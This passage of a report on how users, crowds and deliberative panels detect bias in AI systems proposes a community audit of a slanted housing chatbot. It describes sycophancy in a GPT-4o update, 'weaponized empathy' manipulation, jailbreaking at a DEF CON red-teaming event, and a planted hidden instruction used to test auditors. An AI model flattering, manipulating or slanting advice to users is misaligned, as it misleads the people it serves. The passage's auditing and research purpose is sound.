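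The crowd audit did not measure how often participants would repeat their own choices, so its 52.9% agreement could reflect either noise or real differences of opinion. If participants would have repeated their choices 55% of the time, nearly all their disagreement was noise, whereas a rate of 90% would mean they had firm and conflicting views about which biases matter.

Pooling many answers reduces noise, as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which asked people to compare ways of placing adverts in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its data into random halves. The two halves gave almost the same overall preferences, with a reliability of about 0.97. But an average can be stable even when raters' values conflict, as in the earlier example of tenants who rate a reply 2 and landlords who rate it 8.

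### When disagreement is information

Another test is whether raters' characteristics predict their answers, which they couldn't do if the answers were random. *DICES Dataset* (2023) was an early large attempt to study this. It contains more than 2.5 million safety ratings of 1,340 chatbot conversations. Many people rated each conversation, and they disagreed a great deal. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports that demographic traits systematically predicted part of that disagreement.

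That paper also found that differing principles, rather than demographics, explained why mental-health experts disagreed about chatbots' answers. So expertise does not remove real differences between raters, and grouping raters by demographic traits can miss those differences, as the US and German ratings described earlier also suggest.

PRISM, a dataset that Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, instead let participants write their own prompts, which makes the conversations more natural. However, Stray and colleagues point out that people with different prompts rate different replies, so nobody can calculate what share of a group approves of any given reply. If a tenant dislikes one reply and a landlord likes another, the cause could be a difference in their values or a difference between the replies.

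*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) gave representative samples in five countries the same prompts, with model-generated replies curated by hand to express opposite values. It averaged each person's choices over many prompts, which reduces noise. People within every country still differed substantially, and models' ordinary replies covered some of the values poorly.

Ali and colleagues cite Kraus and Kroll's argument that researchers should preserve disagreement on questions about personal values instead of averaging it away. Publishing each person's answers alongside the ranking would preserve that disagreement. In the crowd audit, readers could then see whether a low-priority case had alarmed no one or had alarmed a few people, perhaps the ones it portrayed.

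Consistent disagreement can also be about facts rather than values. One participant might say every time that it is realistic for women to reach for the siren, while another might say every time that the case is insulting. They may disagree about whether an agent should act on a person's gender at all, which is a question of values, or about how women behave, in which case at least one of them is mistaken.

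## What users and communities have found in systems already in use

In a rating study, researchers choose the replies and ask participants to judge each one. Users of a released system have to notice that something is wrong without being asked, usually while trying to do something else. They have sometimes found problems that the developers had looked for and missed.

### How Twitter users tested a cropping program

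In September 2020 a Twitter user posted a picture of a video call to show that Zoom's software had failed to recognise a Black colleague's face. Twitter automatically cropped the preview to show only the lighter-skinned user. The user swapped the two people's positions and posted the picture again, but the preview still left out the colleague.

Other people also tested Twitter's automatic cropping program. One put Mitch McConnell at one end of a long picture and Barack Obama at the other, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. Someone suggested that McConnell's red tie was the reason, but the preview still showed him after the ties were swapped. Others varied the background, the contrast and the number of people, or tried cartoon characters and dogs. Twitter had said that it tested the program for bias before using it, but now promised to rely less on automatic cropping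 and give users more control.

In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) use the title phrase for cases like this one, in which users detect and investigate a harmful behaviour during ordinary use. Typically, someone notices a problem and tells others, people test possible explanations, and in the best case the company fixes the problem.

The Twitter tests were informative because many changed only one thing. A tenant could try this with the housing chatbot by asking a question once as a tenant and once as a landlord. But a chatbot's answers vary by chance, so a single pair of answers is very weak evidence of a slant. The slanted chatbot would tell only the landlord about the tribunal in 36% of pairs, and an even-handed one would do so in 25%.

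The people who start these audits are also not always lay participants. At least eight of the 15 cases that Shen and colleagues collected began with a researcher, engineer, programmer or technology entrepreneur, though not all of these people worked on AI. Other cases began with small business owners or hotel guests. The collection is weaker evidence about people without technical training than the paper's title suggests.

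### What people notice because they know the context

Shen and colleagues argue that users find harms experts miss because developers often don't share their users' backgrounds and can't foresee every way people will use a product. One team spent months reducing gender and racial bias in a program that captions images. After release, the team learned that the program labelled mosques and synagogues as churches. Anyone on the team could have recognised the error, but apparently nobody had thought to look for it.

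Other errors take local knowledge to recognise. For *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) held four one-hour workshops with 22 public school educators in Hawai‘i, where schools must teach Hawaiian language and culture. Half had come across bias when using AI for their work. One had asked ChatGPT to organise traditional stories across the school year and noticed that it had confused two stories about Maui, a figure in Hawaiian legend. Others had seen Hawaiian phrases that a native speaker would not use in a letter, and pictures that always included hula skirts.

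The researchers also showed the educators a ChatGPT answer about Captain James Cook. In the answer, Hawaiians welcomed Cook at first, tensions grew, and the visit ended with his death in 1779. The answer left out Cook's attempt to kidnap the island's ruling chief and the diseases his crew brought, which killed thousands of Hawaiians. A reader who knows this history can notice the omissions from a single answer. Similarly, a tenant who has used the housing tribunal might notice that a reply leaves it out, but would have no way of knowing that landlords are told about it more often.

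Some of the educators' complaints were about values. They thought a maths problem about picking pineapples gave a shallow picture of Hawai‘i, and some pointed out the fruit's association with the islands' colonisation. Local teachers are much better placed than an engineer elsewhere to judge whether that matters in their classrooms, although 22 of them can't speak for everyone in Hawai‘i.

The workshops were meant to design auditing tools and did not test how reliably educators detect bias. The educators proposed tools that would trace an answer's sources or show whether it reflected Western or Native Hawaiian perspectives. Each workshop opened with a presentation that covered bias in AI, which may have helped participants remember examples or led them to interpret ordinary mistakes as bias.

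### Tools that help people look

The amount of material is one obstacle for a lay auditor. IndieLabel, which Lam and colleagues introduced in 2022, lets people audit a program that classifies online comments as toxic or not. As Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) explain in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, a user labels a small number of examples, and IndieLabel estimates how that person would label the rest. It does this by collaborative filtering, which predicts someone's answers from those of people with similar answers. The user can then look for places where the program disagrees with these predicted labels. Lam and colleagues showed that, with this kind of help, people without technical training could lead an investigation of a whole system. However, the predictions could be wrong for someone with unusual views, so the user needs to check the disagreements by hand.

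WeAudit is a website that helps people audit image generators by making comparisons. In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 45 university students to spend 40 minutes looking for harmful output from the image generator Stable Diffusion. The students could view the results of two prompts side by side, read examples from expert audits and see which topics other students had covered. They used a form to report what they had seen, why it could be harmful and to whom.

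Participants submitted 164 reports, 74% of which compared the results of different prompts. One student thought the pictures of "Pakistani people" looked fine until they appeared next to pictures of "Indian people", which were of noticeably better quality.

Students who read more of the examples reported more problems for each prompt they tried (a correlation of 0.77), but they often submitted close variations on what they had read. When students labelled the groups that a problem affected, 69% of the labels were race or gender. The examples may have helped students find familiar problems while drawing their attention away from others.

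Deng and colleagues then asked 84 paid online participants to check the reports. On average, about 80% of the checkers could understand why the reporter considered the output harmful. This is fairly weak confirmation, because someone can understand a complaint and still think it is mistaken. A majority vote can also reject good reports. In a few cases, every researcher understood the harm but most of the checkers did not, possibly because the reporter belonged to a marginalised group with few members among the checkers.

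The students were told to look for harm, and nobody knew in advance which images were harmful, so the 164 reports can't be divided into hits and false alarms. Using images instead of text probably also made the task easier, since a person can take in eight pictures at a glance but not eight long replies.

### What users complain about

Most users have no auditing tool and are not looking for bias. In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) studied what such users report. They gave 26 college students a browser extension for submitting their ChatGPT conversations over two weeks. For each conversation, the students described what they had wanted and how it had gone, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5.

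Students rated 194 conversations 4.19 on average, but did not achieve their goal in 23.1% of them. One student rated a conversation 4 after 16 follow-up messages, while noting that about a tenth of the content was inaccurate. Conversations with follow-up messages failed 30% of the time, compared with 12% for single exchanges. A company that took high ratings and long conversations as signs of success would miss many of these failures.

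The most common failure was misunderstanding the request, which the model did in 15 of the 45 failed conversations. In another 11, the student was dissatisfied but gave too little detail for the researchers to tell why. None of the six categories of failure concerned bias or values. The conversations may still have contained bias, because the researchers counted a failure only when the student's own rating or comments indicated one. By this measure, a conversation in which a tenant asked the housing chatbot for help, received a well-written letter and never learned about the tribunal would count as a success. The students also chose which conversations to submit, so the 23.1% failure rate covers only those conversations, not everything they did with ChatGPT.

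The 12 researchers who kept diaries for Arzberger and colleagues likewise described mostly unexpected responses and breakdowns. The model invented authors, or described fixes to a program as "bulletproof" when they didn't work. A few entries were closer to value misalignment. One participant asked for publications about movements against slavery and received mostly American ones. Another, who was planning research on distress, received objections to leaving out people in a mental health crisis. Both participants knew enough about their fields to see problems that a student new to either subject might have missed.

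Participants with more technical experience were more willing to experiment with the model, while one participant had no interest in learning how to write better prompts. An audit that relies on users to investigate their own suspicions may therefore get reports mostly from people who enjoy working with computers.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This clearly departed from the company's published rules, which already discouraged sycophancy. The table shows what OpenAI learned from each source.

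| Source | What it indicated |
|---|---|
| Automated tests before release | Behaviour was generally good, but no release test measured sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new model |
| Hands-on testing by OpenAI's experts | Some testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |
| User feedback and internal signals after release | By 27 April, the behaviour clearly fell short of OpenAI's expectations |

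OpenAI released the update because of positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. It changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

User ratings may also have contributed to the problem. The update's training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the part of the training that had kept sycophancy in check. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

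OpenAI's trial measured which replies users liked and how much they used the model, so it doesn't show that they were unable to detect sycophancy. Some may have noticed the flattery and enjoyed it. Others probably didn't notice, like half of the novices in the small sycophancy experiment described earlier. Asking people whether they like a reply is therefore a poor way to find out whether it flatters them.

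The expert testers were professionals who knew OpenAI's rules well. They came closer than the users in the trial to finding the problem, but they did not identify it as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Unlike the users, they were also trying to judge how the model behaved, so this episode does not show that experts are better at noticing flattery.

After the release, OpenAI thanked the people who had spoken up but did not say how many there were. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so if one in 100,000 had complained, OpenAI would have received 5,000 complaints. That many might well alarm a company even if almost everyone else had noticed nothing. The complaints show that some users can detect a strong change in a model's manner within days. Regular users could compare the new version with the one they had used the week before,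 but tenants have no earlier, fairer version of the housing chatbot to compare it with.

### Feeling understood by a chatbot

Users may find it especially hard to suspect a chatbot that seems to know them well. For *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people chat with a companion chatbot called Day over about a month, then interviewed each for two hours. In the interviews, participants saw which topics an AI had picked out of their conversations, read answers it had written on their behalf, and examined the reasons it gave for attributing certain values to them.

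Thirteen participants left convinced that AI can understand human values. In a blind comparison, five preferred the AI's chart of their values to one based on their own survey answers. But the AI's predictions matched the survey only moderately well. It tended to overestimate how much people valued independence and underestimate how much they valued tradition.

Yun and colleagues warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a chatbot uses its apparent understanding of someone to mislead or manipulate them. Suppose the housing chatbot remembers that a tenant hates conflict. It could recommend a polite letter as the best fit for the tenant's personality, and the tenant might feel well looked after and still not know about the tribunal.

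The study did not test such a chatbot, so the warning is plausible but untested. The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts, and most were in their twenties. The participants did show some skepticism. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026), which discusses the same study, reports that they distinguished sharply between understanding values and having them.

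### Public red-teaming

In red-teaming, people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Park and colleagues describe an event at DEF CON, a hacking conference, where more than 2,000 hackers, students and researchers attacked chatbots from companies including Meta, Google and OpenAI. They got around the models' safety rules and obtained instructions for illicit activities. In 2021, Twitter also invited the public to look for harmful biases in its image-cropping program.

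Events like these show that outsiders can find failures, but they mostly test how well people can provoke them. Someone who tricks a chatbot into explaining a crime knows what they were trying to get, whereas a tenant reading a polite letter that a model wrote isn't looking for any particular failure. The number of attempts also matters, because fifty confirmed failures in 100 attempts would be a much higher rate than fifty in 10,000.

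Park and colleagues counted both in an experiment with 71 students, most of whom had never done any red-teaming. The students had 12 minutes to find failures in a shopping chatbot on their own and another 12 with AI assistants that suggested attacks, pointed out possible failures and drafted reports. About half worked alone first, and the rest began with the assistants.

| | Alone | With AI assistants |
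|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 248 | 310 |
| Successful attempts | 11 (4.4%) | 51 (16.5%) |
| Attempts the students rated high or critical in severity | 14% | 43% |

The assistants helped students provoke more failures, although 35 of the 71 had no success with or without them. Students also tried a wider range of attacks with the assistants, but six said the suggestions had limited their thinking.

The results are less encouraging about the students' judgement. The assistant that looked for failures flagged 275 of the 310 attempts, and the students chose the same failure category for 264 of these. Yet only 51 attempts counted as successful. If that count is right, the students agreed with more than 200 false alarms, though the two figures may use different definitions of failure, so the true number could be lower. The students also submitted 150 of 160 reports without changing the AI's draft,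 and one admitted spending little time thinking about them, so a person's name on such a report is weak evidence that the person judged the reply independently.

### Which discoveries become known

A harm enters the public record only if someone notices it, tells others and gets their attention. Shen and colleagues started with prominent cases they knew about, then searched news and social media using words such as "bias" and "harm", so they could not find harms that nobody had noticed or that users had mentioned only to friends. The 15 cases show that users can detect problems, but not what share they detect, because nobody knows how many they missed.

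The attention a complaint gets is also a poor guide to whether it is correct. In January 2019 a user pointed out that Twitter's image-cropping program had cut off the heads of two women in a picture but not those of the two men beside them. Few people joined in, and the complaint had little effect. Booking.com guests found that giving a hotel the lowest mark for everything produced a score of 2.5 out of 10. They were right, and the company eventually changed its system, but the case got little publicity.

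Small business owners attracted far more attention with their suspicion that the review site Yelp hid good reviews of businesses that refused to buy advertising. Their complaints led to almost 700 lawsuits, but nobody proved the bias, and the claims failed for lack of scientific evidence. Shen and colleagues suggest that the campaign grew because the owners' livelihoods were at stake and they could talk to each other on Yelp's forums, though neither of these makes a suspicion more likely to be true.

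The number of users also affects whether a problem becomes public. Suppose each tenant who uses the slanted housing chatbot has a 1 in 5,000 chance of noticing the slant and making it public. In a city where 10,000 tenants use it, the chance that at least one will do so is 86%. In a town with 500 users, it is about 10%. A list of known cases would probably include the city's chatbot and omit the town's, even though each tenant was equally likely to notice the slant and make it public.

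## Designing a community audit of model behaviour

Users usually find problems in released models by accident. In a community audit, organisers give members of the public a sample of a model's conversations and ask them to find and judge departures from a reference standard. Somebody has to write that standard first, and several public consultations on AI that companies and researchers have held since 2023 could help with this.

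### What public deliberations on AI have produced

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked 1,002 US adults to help write rules for a chatbot (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). Participants voted on short statements on a website called Polis, and could add their own after casting 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant statements, which left 275.

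To choose among these, they sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns and multiplied the groups' levels of support:

$$\text{consensus} = P(\text{agree in group A}) \times P(\text{agree in group B})$$

Suppose group A contains two-thirds of the participants. A rule with 99% support in group A and 60% in group B has 86% support overall but scores only 0.59. A rule with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74. The cutoff was about 0.72, so only the second rule would have been included. The researchers then used the same method to train one model on the public's rules and another on Anthropic's existing rules. About half of the ideas in the two sets overlapped, but the public's rules put more weight on objectivity and accessibility.

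OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a consultation with about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each person ranked four possible replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained the ranking. Participants did not discuss the questions with each other or read the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules. A language model then ranked the same replies by applying the Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest.

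Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run deliberative polls on AI with several companies. Its 2023 poll with Meta put 38 proposals to 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*). Among Americans, support for letting a chatbot use past conversations without telling the user fell from 44% to 34%, while support for doing so when users know about it and can delete their history rose from 67% to 78%.

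In November 2025 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a forum on AI agents with 503 people from India and the United States. Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash took part. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to the riskier uses if an agent had to get approval before finalising an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that people wanted agents to adapt to their culture by asking about it rather than guessing from their location or language.

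### Few of them tested a model

These consultations mostly asked what models should do, and did not test whether models do it. OpenAI reports 80% agreement between people's preferences and a program's interpretation of the rules. This figure doesn't show how often ChatGPT follows the rules, because three of the four replies to each prompt were written to represent different opinions. OpenAI tests compliance separately, and *Sharing the latest Model Spec* announced some early results.

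*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) describes a process used to draft policies for AI assistants on medical advice, vaccines and wars. Each run took two weeks and cost about $10,000. The final stage measured public support for the policy, not whether any assistant follows it.

Huang and colleagues came closer, because they trained a model on the public's rules. It did better than the comparison model in all nine categories of a standard test of social bias, but they acknowledge that they had no direct measure of whether it followed its rules. The model tended to agree with the public's rules when they quoted them to it, but a housing chatbot could also agree that tenants deserve to know all their options and then leave out the tribunal. The following year, *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet investigated how closely a model trained in this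 way follows any specific principle.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) scored OpenAI's models against criteria from the company's consultation. Participants had rated and written criteria for a good reply to each prompt, such as warning a manager about the legal risks of refusing to hire women. The researchers reduced these to about four compatible criteria per prompt, and models in the GPT-5 family generally met about two of them.

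To check the criteria, 982 people ranked new replies to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring reply a little over 60% of the time, while the crowd's combined ranking matched the scores on about 75% of pairs. This level of agreement is useful for comparing models in general, but far too rough to settle whether a particular reply is acceptable.

Local organisations have also written their own tests. Before Sri Lanka's 2025 local elections, the Collective Intelligence Project worked with civil society groups there to ask models practical questions about voting. The project's *Democracy and AI* reports that most models gave generic, irrelevant answers, often even when the prompt included local context. The housing chatbot has a similar problem, since its advice to write a polite letter would suit almost any city but leaves out the one service this city provides.

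*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) used past deliberative polls as a reference standard for models' influence on people. In the study, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six models, three-quarters of them about policy proposals from four earlier polls and the rest about travel. Among those who discussed the proposals, opinions on them tended to move in the same direction as they had in the polls. Opinions in the travel group showed no such pattern. The polls had also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, but the conversations with models did not.

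Hewitt and colleagues see the similarity as a sign that the models' influence is broadly beneficial, but they warn that models may change minds in quite different ways from deliberation. The models and the polls' briefings may instead have shared a slant, which would also make opinions move in the same direction. This method can't replace an audit of the housing chatbot, because it measures where opinions end up, while the tenants' problem is that they never hear a particular fact.

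### Who chose the questions

Critics of company-backed deliberations object that the companies decide what the public discusses. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) reviews projects commissioned by Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta chose the four countries for its 2023 forum. The guiding questions of its 2025 forum were how AI agents should be used and where users see the most value in them. Neither covers whether companies should release such agents at all. OpenAI selected the prompts for its consultation and acknowledges that this shaped the feedback.

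The organisers can point out that outside academics and civil society groups vetted the 2025 forum's briefing for balance and accuracy, and that some of them answered participants' questions. Participants also expressed views that companies might not welcome, such as caution about agents that handle money.

Vetting the briefing is a reasonable answer to the charge that it was slanted, but it doesn't add questions that nobody put on the agenda. The Collective Intelligence Project, which helped to vet the material, also advised the forum, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, and it lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft Research among its partners. This doesn't show that it was lenient towards any company, but an audit that could embarrass a company would need to be more independent of the industry.

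The questions can also come from a law. In October 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberation based on a Colorado law about programs that make decisions about people in areas such as housing and health care. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado took part. A city could likewise start from its housing law, and it could also ask the people affected what matters.

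### Letting a community name its own criteria

Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *CALMA*, propose a way to do this. They tested it on a chatbot that teaches history to secondary school students, with 11 students from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and 15 professionals from India. The process has four stages:

1. Participants learn what the chatbot is for and practise the method on an unrelated example, so that the example doesn't suggest answers.
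2. They talk to the chatbot about whatever they like.
3. They label the values they see in its replies, then group similar labels.
4. They meet, explain their labels to each other, and agree on a list of criteria with definitions and examples.

The labels varied widely. One reply traced Thanksgiving to a meal that English settlers shared with the Wampanoag people in 1621. Participants called it "factual", "incomplete" and "racially biased", among other things. When both groups complained of bias, they often meant different things. The Indian group was more concerned with religious and colonial bias, and the MIT group with race and the treatment of Native Americans. A preset question about bias would have hidden this difference.

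The MIT group ended with six criteria and the Indian group with eleven. Soni and colleagues do not present these lists as the views of any community, because neither group was representative. The Indian group also had less time to talk. Twelve of its members met online and lost time to technical problems, while only six MIT students met in person. Early participants labelled parts of replies "summary" or "introduction" until the researchers improved the training, so people need practice before they can label replies well.

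An auditor also has to turn criteria such as "geographic breadth" into questions that a reader can answer about a particular reply, because the criteria alone don't determine what counts as a failure. *AI for Abolition?* (2025) does this with one community's principles. One of its questions is whether a model's output encourages people to lean on their community. For the housing chatbot, "tells people all their options" could become "Does the reply mention the free tribunal when a deposit is in dispute?"

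### The steps of an audit

The evidence so far supports an audit with eight steps:

1. Fix the standard.
2. Sample conversations, including matched pairs.
3. Recruit a general panel and an affected panel.
4. Brief both panels neutrally.
5. Have members rate the conversations in private.
6. Have them discuss the conversations, with rotated facilitators.
7. Have them rate the conversations again in private.
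8. Record dissent.

Nobody has tested this whole sequence, so the case for it rests on evidence about its parts.

### Fixing the standard

Organisers should write down the standard they will judge the model by before anyone reads a transcript. Otherwise they could adjust it to fit what they find, and almost any model would fail some rule invented afterwards. If the standard is a company's published rules, organisers need to record the version and ask the business that runs the chatbot for any instructions it has given it. If the standard is the community's considered judgement, a panel must first meet to decide, for example, what a housing adviser owes to tenants and landlords.

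A general rule will leave some cases unclear. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, describes how courts clarify a rule by applying it to varied cases. A panel could do the same by attaching a few decided examples to its rule. For instance, it could decide that a reply needn't mention the tribunal when a tenant asks how to clean a carpet before moving out, but must mention it when a landlord has refused to return the tenant's deposit.

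### Sampling conversations and matched pairs

To show how often a problem occurs, the audit has to include randomly chosen real conversations as well as complaints. Auditors must get users' consent and remove their names. Real conversations also include uses that nobody planned for, and may reveal slants that depend on what a chatbot remembers about a user.

They are less useful for comparing tenants with landlords, who ask about different things. Matched pairs solve this by changing who is asking and keeping everything else the same. An auditor could ask, "My landlord is keeping €600 of my deposit for a stained carpet. What can I do?" The matching question would be, "I'm keeping €600 of my tenant's deposit for a stained carpet, and the tenant objects. What can I do?" *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) uses pairs like this to study how the quality of advice varies between people who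 all receive an answer, as the housing chatbot's users do.

*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) gives instructions for writing the second half of a pair. The writer keeps every fact the task needs and removes cues that should not affect the answer, such as names, status or a stated opinion. The new version must not mention what the writer removed or tell the model to ignore it. A copy of the model with no memory of the first conversation then answers.

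Deciding which cues should not affect the answer requires a judgement about values. A tenant and a landlord need different advice about evidence, so many differences between the replies they receive will be harmless. But the tribunal is free and open to both, so there is no obvious reason for the model to mention it to only one of them.

A difference within a pair can also come from the wording. *Compared to What?* (2026) points out that earlier tests assumed the changed attribute caused any difference, although models also react to rewordings that preserve meaning. It uses these rewordings as a baseline. Suppose that replacing "What can I do?" with "What are my options?" raises mentions of the tribunal by 15 percentage points. A 20-point gap between tenants and landlords would be much weaker evidence that the model treats them differently. If the rewording changes mentions by only two points,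 the gap is much more convincing.

The organisers also need to ask each question many times to rule out chance. They could collect 100 replies to each side, using several versions of the question, and show panel members bundles of 25 replies to tenants beside 25 replies to landlords. Fifty replies of 150 words each take about half an hour to read.

People still have to interpret the pairs, and they differ in how readily they see bias. In *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025), graders compared models' answers to matched questions about patients. They found bias in 26% of cases overall, but the rate differed significantly between graders. An audit therefore needs several readers for each bundle.

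### Recruiting and briefing the panels

A lottery with quotas is the best way to choose the general panel, which decides whether a difference is acceptable. The affected panel consists of people who have been through a deposit dispute, including some small landlords. A lottery would select very few of them. This panel's main job is to notice what a model omits, as the teachers in Hawai‘i did when one left out part of their history.

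The panels should work separately at first, because a general panel might vote down a good report from an affected person. The student audit of an image generator showed this risk. Soni and colleagues also warn that group discussions can reproduce the power relations of wider society, and suggest smaller sessions for people whom others might talk over.

Organisers should not tell either panel that they suspect a bias towards landlords, since warnings can lead people to find whatever bias they expect. But some members could not notice that the tribunal is missing unless the briefing mentioned it, and mentioning only the tribunal would reveal what to look for. A reasonable compromise is to list all the city's housing services, including the tribunal. Tenants' and landlords' organisations should both check the list. Organisers can also mix in deliberately slanted bundles and bundles known to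 be sound, to measure how well the panels detect problems.

### Private ratings and discussion

Members should first rate the conversations alone, because discussion would spread one person's mistakes to the rest. The form can begin with a factual question, such as whether one set of replies includes information the other leaves out, and ask for an example. People in the book experiment who reported bias were usually right about which books the chatbot was promoting, so a specific example is a useful clue that others can check.

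The form should ask how serious the difference is, on a scale from 0 to 10, only after that. If people are asked about fairness first, their answers may mostly reflect whether they liked the replies. The scale needs fixed ends because mock jurors agreed with each other much more when they used such scales than when they chose amounts of money.

Discussion then lets people share what they noticed. One member may have noticed that a landlord's reply mentioned the tribunal, while another wondered why the tenants' replies all sounded alike. Organisers should randomly move facilitators between tables from session to session, since a facilitator who states an opinion can change votes. Organisers can then see from the records whether a table's ratings shift whenever a certain facilitator is there. A facilitator should not work for the company, and an AI facilitator should not run on the model under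 audit.

After the discussion, everyone rates the same bundles again in private. Soni and colleagues also had people rank their criteria alone before and after discussion, which makes its effect visible. The Finnish experiments found that asking people whether they changed their minds is a poor substitute. The first ratings are better for counting how many people noticed a fault on their own, while the second are closer to a considered judgement about how much it matters.

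### Recording dissent

A summary that keeps only what most people agree on can omit the most useful information. Hitzig and colleagues published their criteria both in full and as a short, consistent list. For a question about polygyny in rural Senegal, the full list included one criterion to avoid religious commentary unless the user asked for it and another to include relevant Islamic context. The short list included neither. They acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant views among their participants.

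Participants may not want a consensus. After the CALMA discussions, the MIT students thought the format had helped them agree, but the Indian participants were divided. Some blamed the lack of time, and others said they had been unwilling to compromise.

An audit should publish the number of people on each side of a disagreement and let the minority write down its reasons. It should also identify which disagreements are about facts, so that somebody can check the facts.

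### How many flags are enough

The organisers also need a rule for what to do when only some members notice a problem. Suppose 12 people separately read a bundle with a fault, and each has a 15% chance of noticing it. That is about the share of book buyers who reported bias in the chatbot that hid its persuasion. Suppose each person also has a 5% chance of flagging a sound bundle. The chance that at least one of them flags a bundle is

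$$1-(1-p)^{12}$$

where *p* is each person's chance of flagging it. This gives 86% for the faulty bundle and 46% for the sound one. The table compares this rule with stricter ones.

| Flags needed | Chance of catching a faulty bundle | Chance of flagging a sound bundle |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 86% | 46% |
| At least 2 | 56% | 12% |
| At least 3 | 26% | 2% |
| A majority (7 or more) | 0.07% | Almost zero |

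Requiring a majority to flag the fault would catch it only about once in 1,500 tries. But if a single flag were enough, almost half of the bundles without the fault would count against the chatbot.

These figures assume that the members judge independently, but some faults are harder for everyone to notice. Suppose each person has a 28% chance of noticing half of the faults and a 2% chance of noticing the other half. The average is still 15%, but the chance that at least one of the 12 notices a fault falls from 86% to 60%. If all 12 notice and miss exactly the same faults, that chance falls to 15%.

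A group can catch more faults when some members are much better at noticing them than others. If two members each have a 60% chance of noticing each fault and the other ten each have a 6% chance, the average is again 15%, but the group catches 91% of faults, assuming that members are otherwise independent. This is another reason to include people who know how deposit disputes work.

### Checking the flags

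Since strict rules miss most faults and lenient ones flag too many faultless bundles, one flag should be enough to start a check but not to reach a verdict. For the housing chatbot, a participant might flag that it mentions the tribunal more often to landlords than to tenants. The checkers would then collect 100 new replies to each group and count how many mention the tribunal. They need new replies because the gap in the first bundle may be due to chance, and recounting that bundle would only show the same gap.

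If the checkers confirm a flag when the new replies mention the tribunal at least 12 percentage points more often to landlords, they would confirm about 89% of slants as large as this chatbot's. They would also wrongly confirm about 5% of flags against an even-handed chatbot that mentions the tribunal half the time.

Suppose an audit covers 100 bundles, each on a different topic, and 10 have a fault of this size. The table shows the expected results of three rules, assuming the 12 readers are independent and the checks are equally accurate for every topic.

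| Rule | Faults found (of 10) | Sound bundles wrongly flagged (of 90) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flag, no check | 8.6 | 41 | 17% |
| Three flags, no check | 2.6 | 1.8 | 60% |
| One flag, then a check | 7.6 | 2.1 | 78% |

The check removes most of the false alarms while keeping most of the real faults. This takes about 50 checks of 200 replies each, or 10,000 replies in total. A program can collect these and search them for the word "tribunal", if the company allows that many automated questions.

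Flags about tone need a different kind of check from flags about facts. A housing lawyer can look up whether a reply gives the wrong deadline, but there is no particular word to count when a member says that the replies talk down to tenants. To check that, a new group could rate replies to tenants and to landlords in random order, with clues about who was asking removed, and without knowing what the flag said.

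A confirmed difference may still be acceptable. The general panel can decide this by majority in its second private ratings, because the question is now what the community thinks, not whether anyone has noticed. If the affected panel disagrees, the organisers should publish both verdicts. Tenants who have lost a deposit may well judge the missing tribunal more harshly than people who have never needed it, and the city would have to decide how much weight to give their experience.

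## Testing whether a community audit is valid

A community audit produces a list of confirmed faults and a verdict on whether each one matters. Before a city relies on either, it needs some evidence that panels notice real faults, report few false ones, and would reach much the same verdicts if the audit were repeated. Noticing is easier to test than judging, because researchers can plant faults and record where they are.

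### Mixing planted and clean cases

To test the housing audit, a researcher could set up two versions of the chatbot. One has a hidden instruction to mention the tribunal less often to tenants, and the other has a neutral instruction of similar length, so that the versions don't differ in some incidental way. Both answer the same questions. A program sorts the answers into bundles, gives each bundle a random code and shuffles the order. Someone who has no contact with the panels keeps the list of codes until all the ratings are in.

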